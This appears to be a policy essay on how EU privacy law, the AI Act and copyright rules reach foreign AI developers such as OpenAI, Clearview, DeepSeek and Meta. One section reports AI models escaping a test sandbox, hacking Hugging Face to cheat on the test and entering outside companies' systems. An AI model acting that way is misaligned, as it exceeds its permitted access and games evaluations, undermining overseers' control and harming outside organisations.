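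The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI on 18 March 2026 because the wrong country's regulator had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with its main or only EU office in one member state normally deals with that state's regulator, which leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such an office on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings.

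The judge rejected the Garante's argument that it could still punish violations that were over by that date. She held that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the previous authority has already made a final decision, relying on an opinion from the EU's board of privacy regulators. Other national regulators had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland for this reason. The judge didn't rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law, or on its objection that the Garante had misapplied Article 3(2).

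Italy got results from its ban, which led OpenAI to change its product within a month. The fine came nineteen months after the ban and has so far cost OpenAI only legal fees and the price of a bank guarantee. OpenAI's later move to Dublin gave the Irish regulator more leverage, and Italians now depend on that regulator for most purposes, though an Italian regulator can still take provisional measures in an emergency.

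### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that copies photographs of faces from the public internet and has tens of billions of them in its database. When a police force or security agency uploads a picture of somebody, Clearview's software returns similar faces with related information. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that French, Italian and Greek regulators have fined the company.

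The British case has produced the fullest explanation of how Article 3(2) applies. Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In May 2022 its regulator, the Information Commissioner, fined Clearview just over £7.5 million and ordered it to delete data about people in the UK. By then Clearview had stopped serving British organisations, according to Clifford Chance's *Clearview AI appeals the ICO's monetary penalty notice* (2023), so Britain had no sales to block. The photographs had also already left the country.

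In 2023, a tribunal ruled for Clearview. It accepted that the company's work was related to monitoring people in the UK, but held that the work fell outside the law because Clearview served foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* reversed that decision in October 2025. The judges interpreted "monitoring" broadly, so that it can include software collecting and sorting data for possible later use, even if no human is watching anyone. They also held that the law covers a company whose data handling is related to monitoring by others, such as its customers. They sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the rules.

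Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three issues: whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work is related to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign governments exempts it. The campaign group Privacy International told the court that a private company can't claim the immunity of the states it works for. The court had not published a judgment by early December 2026.

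Clearview argues that an order to delete British data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). British faces may be hard to separate from the rest because a photograph scraped from the internet doesn't reliably show where the person lives. A company that wanted to stay in the British market might therefore comply everywhere, but Clearview has little British revenue to protect, so an expensive duty gives it more reason to refuse.

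Whether Clearview can refuse to comply depends on whether the order can be enforced. A state has little power over a company with no presence or property on its territory unless courts elsewhere help, and those courts often decline to enforce foreign judgments that conflict with their own country's basic values. So even if the British regulator wins, it might have no way to enforce its order. Still, Clearview has fought the case through three levels of court, so it presumably expects a defeat to harm it, perhaps by driving away customers in other countries.

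Americans have a more direct route, because an American court can enforce its orders against an American company. The class action they brought against Clearview at home hasn't given them much yet. They reached a settlement, but a federal appeals court later threw it out, partly over benefits that Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* describes as "meager."

### DeepSeek and the limits of blocking an app

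The Chinese AI company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when millions of people downloaded its chatbot within days. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked what personal data the service collected, from what sources and for what purpose, and whether DeepSeek stored it in China. The two companies behind the chatbot answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante (2025) called this answer "entirely unsatisfactory", ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

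The companies' position was weak under Article 3(2), which covers free services offered to people in the EU. DeepSeek also had no EU office, so it could not have the case moved to another country's regulator as OpenAI did. The order took effect at once, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy, according to Techzine's *Italy blocks Chinese DeepSeek over privacy concerns*. Apple and Google have large businesses in Italy, which gave them reason to comply with the order regardless of DeepSeek's view of its own position there.

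But people could also use the model without the app. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, points out that the weights stayed free to download after the ban, including from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Once people have copied a file to other websites and file-sharing networks, no regulator can remove every copy.

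How much this matters depends on the purpose of the ban. The Garante wanted to protect Italians' data, and blocking the app largely achieved this, since people who run DeepSeek's model on their own computers don't have to send their conversations to China. The block did nothing, however, about personal data that DeepSeek may have used in training. If the concern is that a model could help people do harm, such as breaking into computer networks, blocking the app achieves very little because the weights are the dangerous part. CEPS adds that DeepSeek's models have weaker safeguards than American ones, and that the security firm Palo Alto Networks found DeepSeek R1's safeguards easy to get around.

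CEPS proposes putting legal duties on the platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. As with app stores, European regulators can press a platform that has European users and customers even when the developer ignores them. These duties would probably work on ordinary businesses, which want a convenient and lawful source, but would do much less to stop criminals, who can find a copy elsewhere. Someone outside Europe could also use the model to attack a hospital in Lisbon, and even a well-enforced European ban on downloading it would not stop them.

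## The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

Italy's privacy regulator could act against ChatGPT and DeepSeek because both services handled personal data. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the models themselves, including how a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and guards it against theft. The Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. The duties for such models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

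Just before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring but kept the main duties for general-purpose models. The account below follows the text as it has stood since July 2026, which is shown in a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

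### How a developer without a European office comes under the Act

Article 2 applies the Act to any *provider* that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, so it can cover a California developer with no office, staff or servers in the EU. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. *Placing on the market* means making the model available in the EU for the first time. A free release counts if it is part of a commercial activity.

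The Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on how it interprets these terms. According to the Commission's summary, a developer can place a model on the market through a download, an app, a cloud service or an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Some models that a company uses only internally also count as placed on the market. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's top court can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

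This is territorial extension in Scott's sense. A release in Europe triggers the Act, and the developer then has to account for work it did in California. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. In 2026, a dispute arose over how that exclusion fits with the duties on the riskiest models.

### Models supplied through another company

Suppose the Californian developer licenses its model to a firm in Toronto, which builds it into a legal research tool and sells the tool in Germany. Under the 2025 guidelines, the developer is still the provider even if it has never dealt with a European customer, because its model reached the EU market inside the tool.

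The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally ruling out both the model's use in the EU and its integration into products meant for sale there. If the Toronto firm sells its tool in Germany anyway, the firm becomes the model's provider and has to document a training process it did not run. Most firms in that position would presumably switch to another model.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to take more than 10^25, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning. Even then, the company only has to document what it changed.

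These rules make it easy to leave the European market. A developer that expects little profit from Europe can exclude it with a few lines in a licence, and the Act then does not govern how the developer trains or tests the model.

### The representative and the paperwork

Article 54 requires a foreign developer to appoint an authorised representative established in the EU before placing a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the developer has prepared its documentation and met its other duties. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and hands over information to the *AI Office*, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

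So a firm that the developer pays also has a duty to report on the developer. The AI Office can send its demands to the representative, which makes it harder for a company to claim that it does not operate in a place, as DeepSeek did in Italy. But Article 54 does not make the representative pay the developer's fines, so the representative helps the regulator obtain information more than money.

Article 53 gives every provider four further duties:

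- to keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to regulators on request;
- to explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which raises its own dispute about training abroad;
- to publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of free, open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documentation, give other companies information about the model or appoint a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

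### Systemic-risk models

The Act adds safety duties for a *systemic-risk model*, a general-purpose model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic-risk model, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

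A common approximation shows which models the threshold covers. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data):

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so the presumption applies. It doesn't apply to a model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data, which takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

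A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their training runs, they may have to do this before training ends. They can argue that a particular model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold.

Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

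The words "at Union level" limit what the Act does for people elsewhere. A developer has to consider an attack on hospitals in Lisbon, but no duty in Article 55 mentions hospitals in Nairobi. In practice the two risks mostly overlap, because an attacker would use the same model abilities in either city. But a developer could easily overlook a risk confined to Nairobi, such as the model's failure to recognise dangerous requests in Swahili.

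### Information, access, withdrawal and fines

Only the Commission enforces these duties, so a developer can't move its case to a more convenient member state, as OpenAI moved its Italian privacy case by setting up in Dublin.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

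Article 93 also lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk when an evaluation has given serious cause for concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make promises the developer offers there binding.

Article 101 allows fines for breaching the duties, failing to give information or access, or refusing to carry out a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication.

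Microsoft shows how large the ceiling can be. Its turnover in fiscal 2025 was $281.7 billion, so the calculation is:

0.03 × $281.7 billion = $8.45 billion

That is far above €15 million, so the percentage sets the limit. The limit is based on turnover in the financial year before the decision, so a fine imposed in late 2026 would use the year that ended in June 2026. For a start-up with a turnover of €40 million, 3% is €1.2 million, so the limit is €15 million, more than a third of its turnover. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

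The 7% figure that press reports often quote, with a floor of €35 million, applies to uses of AI that the Act bans outright, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a reproduction of the consolidated law. At that rate, Microsoft's maximum fine would be $19.7 billion, but a developer would not face it for neglecting its safety testing.

Because the fine depends on worldwide turnover, it can exceed everything a company earns in Europe, which makes it risky to sell there and ignore the law. If compliance cost Microsoft a hypothetical $60 million, a 1% chance of the maximum fine would cost it more on average, at $84.5 million. Actual fines would probably be far below the maximum, and the Commission would have trouble collecting one from a company with no property in the EU, as Britain may with Clearview. Closing the market to such a company is a more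 credible threat than fining it.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify what counts as adequate testing or security. Independent experts worked out many of the details in the *Code of Practice*, a voluntary document published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of systemic-risk models. A developer can follow the Code to show that it meets the Act's duties, but one that doesn't sign must show that it meets them in another adequate way.

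The safety chapter requires a signatory to write a framework stating which levels of risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches them. The signatory must examine four dangers for each model the chapter covers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must then send the AI Office a report on the model and its safeguards. The chapter also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

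Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among about two dozen companies on the Code's first list of signatories in August 2025. No large Chinese developer was on it. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter and criticised the other parts, particularly the copyright rules, as harmful to innovation. Both companies are still bound by the Act. xAI must find its own way to meet the duties on transparency and copyright, and Meta must do the same for all the duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been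 able to demand proof that they comply.

xAI's choice suggests that companies signed most readily where they had already made similar promises. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to define levels of risk they would not accept. Both xAI and Meta were among them. So xAI accepted in Europe roughly what it had accepted in Seoul, and declined the parts that were new. Meta's refusal doesn't fit this pattern, since it turned down the safety chapter too.

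### Products kept out of Europe

Meta also used its licences to keep some models away from European developers. The licence for the image-handling versions of Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gave no rights to people living in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. Meta did the same for Llama 4 in April 2025. Both licences exempted end users of products containing the models, so someone living in Germany could use an American app built on Llama 4, but a German company could not build its own.

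That exception may undo the legal effect of the exclusion and leave Meta as the provider. The Commission's guidelines require a developer to rule out integration into products meant for the EU, but Meta's licence allows such integration if a non-European company does it. Meta released both models before August 2025, so any duties for them would not start until August 2027.

It is also doubtful that the AI Act was the main reason for the exclusion. When Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its multimodal models from Europe, it cited an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its dispute with regulators at the time was about training on Europeans' posts, which is a matter for the GDPR. Other well-known delays had similar causes:

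| Product | Delay in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Opened to users in the US and Britain in March 2023, in the EU in July 2023 | Privacy law |
| Meta AI assistant | Paused in June 2024, launched in March 2025 | Privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Launched in the US in October 2024, in the EU in April 2025 | Competition rules for large platforms |

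The companies delayed all three products in Europe but eventually released them there. None of these delays shows that a duty in the AI Act made a developer change a model, let alone change it for the rest of the world.

### The first requests for information

In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's powers took effect, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. By 31 July, the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

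The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents model providers before the AI Office. Other reports are consistent with that date, though most give the day the news came out. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission publicly confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). It did not name them, but Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they were in the United States,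 Europe and Asia.

Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Far fewer may have had to answer questions about safety. Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models also got requests, while others did not because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The safety questions covered protection against model theft by people or AI, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring of how customers use a model after release.

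These letters were a mild first step. Mätzler gives their title as "Simple request for information", and Euractiv explains that a company that ignores one gets another request before it risks a fine for not answering. The Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and planned to intensify them after August.

The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that uses the new powers. Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the whole office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the Commission announced another 38 on 31 July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank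 Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Commission can bring in outside experts, but it needs enough technical staff of its own to judge whether a developer's answers are credible.

### Does the Act cover an accident during testing?

By October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the July incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. This was reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks incidents with AI agents. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The question affects other developers too. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI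 Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

The companies' best argument is that Article 2 excludes testing done before a model reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system in its intended setting. The phrase is hard to apply to a model that escapes from a laboratory test.

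The Commission can rely on Article 55, which covers systemic risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would mean little if the Act excluded everything before release. The exclusion also applies only to models that are not yet on the market, so the argument for excluding a test is much weaker if the company was testing a model it already sold in Europe, or an updated version of one.

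The Commission may not need to settle this. Virkkunen said that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, which are all duties a developer has for models already on sale. When the AI Office checks those models, it can ask how the company controls its tests without claiming authority over every experiment in San Francisco. But if a company tests a model and never releases it in Europe, this approach gives the AI Office little basis for asking about those tests.

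*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still covering the questioning of OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, and by early December the Commission had announced no fine or withdrawal of a model. Parts of the procedure for fines were also unfinished. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), a draft from October would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and six kinds of investigative step could restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

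### Did the Act change safety practices worldwide?

A European safety duty for frontier models could also help people elsewhere. Training a separate model for Europe, the early forking that Siegmann and Anderljung described, is so expensive that a developer that stays in the European market will nearly always comply worldwide. If it tests whether its model can help someone make bioweapons, or protects the weights from theft, people in Nairobi benefit as much as people in Lisbon. Customer monitoring need not extend worldwide, because a company can watch European accounts more closely than others.

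It is much harder to show that the Act caused the testing and security in the first place. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the same month as the Seoul commitments. All of this was at least a year before the Act's duties applied. OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed in 2024 to let American and British government institutes test their models.

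California passed its own law, SB 53, in September 2025. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Most of these companies also sell in Europe, so any change in their behaviour since then could be due to SB 53, the EU AI Act, or both.

| Practice | Causes other than the Act | Likely effect of the Act |
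|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Company policies from 2023, Seoul, SB 53 | Small for the leading companies, perhaps larger for late adopters |
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Company policies, Seoul, government institutes | Mostly more thorough records |
| Sending a regulator a risk report on each model | SB 53 requires a narrower report, on risks from internal use | Probably large |
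| Reporting serious incidents to a government | SB 53 from January 2026 | Large at first, now shared with California |
| Publishing a summary of training data | A separate Californian law from January 2026 | Weak before enforcement began |

The Act's clearest effect is on what companies tell regulators. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, according to Euractiv. Governments outside Europe have no right to see such a report, so their people benefit only if the AI Office acts on it or shares it.

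The training-data summary is a useful comparison because developers had not already promised it in Seoul. If the law alone had been enough to move them, they should have published good summaries from August 2025, but many did not. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that larger providers were reluctant to share information, including this summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). In August many developers had still published only a cursory summary or none, according to Euractiv. This makes it more likely that the safety work of the same period came mainly from the companies' own policies. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a detailed summary could expose a company to copyright lawsuits, while a safety framework carries less legal risk.

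xAI is a better candidate for a real effect. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but released one only in August 2025, a few weeks after signing the Code's safety chapter and after the Act's duties began. The timing fits the Act. It also fits a company that was late in keeping its Seoul promise.

A law can also matter by preventing companies from abandoning practices they adopted voluntarily. A developer under pressure from rivals can quickly rewrite its own policy, but it would still have to comply with Article 55. This may be the Act's most important effect, though it would be hard to detect because companies would simply continue what they were already doing.

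### Evidence that would separate the causes

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and its main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The model in the earlier example, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, therefore falls under the EU's safety duties but not California's. If developers test models between the two thresholds more thoroughly when they sell them in Europe than when they don't, the EU Act is more likely than SB 53 to be the reason.

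A comparison over time could help too. Suppose researchers score developers on ten safety practices before and after August 2025. Those that sell in Europe rise from 5 to 8, and those that don't rise from 4 to 6. The estimated effect of the Act is the difference between the two changes:

(8 − 5) − (6 − 4) = 1

The other two points of improvement would reflect whatever affected every company, such as public alarm or better testing methods. With so few frontier developers, one unusual company could change the result. The estimate would be too low if companies outside the European market copied those inside it, or if companies had prepared for the Act in advance. Such preparation is plausible even for the early policies, because the European Parliament voted for rules on foundation models in June 2023, three months before Anthropic published its policy.

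Companies' internal records would be stronger evidence. A memo showing that a developer added a test, delayed a release or hired a security team because of a question from the AI Office would link the Act to a particular change. So would a binding commitment under Article 93 that the company then applied to its product everywhere. Another check is how developers test the models they withhold from Europe. If Meta tested those models as thoroughly as the ones it offered there, European law was probably not the reason for the testing.

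The requests of August 2026 may give the earliest answer. If providers publish the missing training-data summaries within months of the requests, after a year of not publishing them despite the legal duty, enforcement is the obvious explanation. For safety practices, the evidence would be a change that the AI Office had asked for, that neither California nor the company's own policy required, and that the company also made for customers outside Europe.

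## The copyright duty that covers training outside Europe

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and especially with requests from authors and publishers to keep their work out of data mining. The Act's preamble adds that this holds wherever the training took place. This provision goes further than any other part of the Act in regulating conduct abroad, since it applies a European rule about copying to a company in California even when all the copying happened there.

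### The opt-out and recital 106

Training a language model involves copying huge amounts of text, and copying normally needs the rightsholder's permission. A 2019 EU directive made an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to find information such as patterns and trends. Under Article 4, anyone may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not opted out. For material on the open web, the opt-out should be machine-readable. Many websites use robots.txt, a small file that lists the pages that crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should not visit.

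The AI Act requires developers to identify and respect these opt-outs using state-of-the-art technology. In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, Quintais (2025) finds it unclear whether a developer must comply fully, make a reasonable effort or merely have a policy on paper, though he thinks the wording calls for some real compliance. Quintais, who teaches copyright law at the University of Amsterdam, wrote the paper for the Lisbon Council, a think tank that received support for the project from Meta and Google.

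The claim about training abroad comes from the European Commission's text of *Recital 106*, which applies the duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying took place. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it, while the articles contain the rules. The EU's top court has repeatedly held that a recital cannot create rights or duties by itself. But a recital can help a judge interpret an unclear article, so the dispute is whether Recital 106 explains Article 53(1)(c) or adds to it.

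The article's wording supports either side. It requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and if that law doesn't cover copying in California, a developer who ignores an opt-out there hasn't broken it. But the article also requires developers to identify and respect opt-outs, and a newspaper's opt-out is on its website wherever the crawler is. On that second reading, the recital only clears up an ambiguity.

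### A newspaper archive copied in the United States

Suppose an American company trains a model on a German newspaper's archive, which carries a machine-readable opt-out. All the copying takes place in the United States, and the company then offers the model in Germany.

| | Training in the United States | Offering the model in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright law | Applies, and allows the copying if it is "fair use" | Doesn't apply |
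| EU and German copyright law | Don't apply, on the usual view | Apply to any copies in the model or its answers, but not to the earlier training |
| AI Act | Doesn't prohibit the training | Requires a policy on opt-outs, which covers the American training if recital 106 is effective |

Fair use is a flexible defence that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. It has no equivalent of the European opt-out, so ignoring an opt-out would not by itself decide a case. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta over training on books, but the judge in Meta's case warned that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

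EU and German law don't apply to the training because copyright is territorial, meaning that each country's copyright covers only acts on its own territory. The newspaper could try suing in Germany. Quintais is unsure whether a German court could hear the case, while Milejska (2026), in *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, thinks it could, because the newspaper suffered the damage in Germany. Winning would be harder because an EU regulation known as Rome II requires the court to apply the law of the country for which the newspaper claims protection. A claim under German law would fail because nobody copied anything in Germany, and a claim under US law would meet the fair use defence.

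The Commission could still restrict the model in Europe or fine the company under the AI Act, though the newspaper would get none of the money from a fine. Milejska calls this a dual-track system, in which a developer can defeat the copyright claim and still face a penalty from the regulator.

The result could change if the model has memorised some of the articles. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics, and that the exception for data mining did not cover this. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that an image model from Stability AI did not store copies of photographs owned by the agency Getty Images. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that any of it took place in Britain, but the court still examined what the model contained.

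### A condition of sale or exported copyright

Alexander Peukert, a copyright scholar in Frankfurt, distinguishes three readings of the duty, which Quintais discusses in *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog. On the minimalist reading, developers must respect opt-outs only where EU copyright law already applies, so the duty doesn't cover a model trained entirely in Japan, where the rules on data mining are more permissive. On the maximalist reading, the duty covers all training of any model offered in Europe. On the intermediate reading, it covers training abroad only if the developer collected pages from servers in the EU.

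Quintais accepted in the post that collecting pages from European servers could make EU copyright law apply. In his 2025 paper, he was more doubtful that anyone could apply a test based on server location. Large websites keep copies of their pages on servers around the world to load faster, so a crawler in Oregon might receive the German newspaper from a machine in Virginia. The EU's top court has refused to base jurisdiction on a server whose location is uncertain.

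The maximalist reading has a strong defence. The legal scholar Giuseppe Abbamonte, as Quintais reports, sees the duty as a requirement for entering the market, based on the Act's general rule, which covers anyone who places a model on the EU market. No developer has to sell in Germany, and the Act only sets a condition for selling the model in Europe, as other product rules do. It doesn't make the copying in California illegal or give the newspaper damages for it.

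Other defenders go further. Malte Stieper and Michael Denga argue that the Act gives the EU's copyright directives direct effect on companies outside Europe. Eleonora Rosati argues that copying is an essential step in making a model, so EU copyright law can govern it once the model is available in Europe. If she is right, the newspaper could sue for infringement without waiting for the Commission. Quintais answers that copyright law treats the copying and the later release as separate acts with separate rules. His answer is convincing, because Rosati's reasoning would let every country where people can use a model apply its own copyright law to the same training run.

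Milejska agrees with Quintais that the Act does not change the rules on copyright infringement. But she thinks the Act's condition on market access applies to training abroad, while Quintais thinks the recital goes beyond the article it is meant to explain. The EU could answer this drafting objection by moving one sentence from the recital into Article 53. Quintais also finds it strange to fine a company for breaking EU copyright law when it has obeyed all the copyright law that applied to it, and moving the sentence would not answer that objection.

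The EU's timber rule avoids this problem because it requires loggers to have obeyed the law of the country where they cut the tree. Recital 106 holds developers to EU copyright law even when they did the copying in a country where that law was not in force. Both set conditions on sales in Europe, but the copyright duty replaces the other country's decision about what is lawful there instead of enforcing it.

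### A level playing field

The recital's stated reason is that no provider should gain a competitive advantage in the European market by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's. A developer in Paris that trains its models there has to leave out the newspaper's archive or pay for a licence. Without the recital, an American rival could use the archive for free and sell a better or cheaper model to the same German customers. The Paris company could also escape the rule by moving its training to Japan, and Europe would lose the work without any benefit to the newspaper.

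Critics can reply that wages, electricity prices and many other things that affect a product's cost differ between countries, and that importing countries don't usually cancel out these differences. Quintais also doubts that applying the rule abroad would bring creators more money. He questions how much of an advantage the foreign developer has, since the EU's exception sets fairly clear conditions, while a company relying on fair use may discover years later that its use didn't qualify.

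A gap in the duty also weakens the case for it. The duty binds model providers but not the organisations that collect training data for them, such as Common Crawl, which gathers web pages, and LAION, which prepares datasets. A developer that uses a ready-made dataset may have no good way to tell which pages in it carried an opt-out.

A company would have to fork its model early in development to leave the archive out only for European customers, so one that keeps selling in Europe will probably leave it out everywhere. American users would then get a model trained without the archive, even if American law allowed the company to use it.

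EU countries also protect the work of American publishers under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. So the recital, read literally, would let the Commission ask whether a Californian company had respected a New York newspaper's opt-out during training in California. The dispute's only real link to Europe would be the market there for the finished model.

### The Code of Practice, the court and proposals for reform

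Under the Code of Practice, a company can avoid the argument over the recital by agreeing to respect opt-outs everywhere. Quintais found signs of this approach in the first draft of November 2024. He called it "voluntary extraterritoriality" and preferred it to a duty imposed through a recital. The third draft no longer mentioned recital 106, and he thought the text could be read either way.

Signatories to the final copyright chapter promise to have a copyright policy for all the general-purpose models they place on the EU market, to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, and not to get around paywalls. These promises contain no exception for crawlers outside Europe, so the more natural reading is that they apply everywhere. Meta and xAI, the companies most likely to make the Commission defend the recital, didn't sign the chapter and aren't bound by it.

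The EU's top court has not yet ruled on training abroad. Its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google, began when a Hungarian publisher complained that Google had used its news articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. At a hearing in March 2026, the court asked whether training abroad puts Google beyond the reach of EU copyright rules (Preiss, 2026, *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges*).

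Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General advising the court on the case, recommended on 3 November that the judges leave the questions on training unanswered, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, press release, 2026). If the judges agree, the judgment probably won't settle whether recital 106 works.

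Szpunar did say that the data-mining exception generally allows training. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), an article on a German trade site, developers relying on the exception may not take material from obvious pirate sites or break through technical barriers, and they must respect opt-outs, for which robots.txt is a suitable tool. But in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar warned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional. He had less difficulty with territory in the case of Gemini's answers, where he found that EU law could legitimately regulate the use of press articles. His opinion does not bind the court, which had not yet ruled as of early December 2026.

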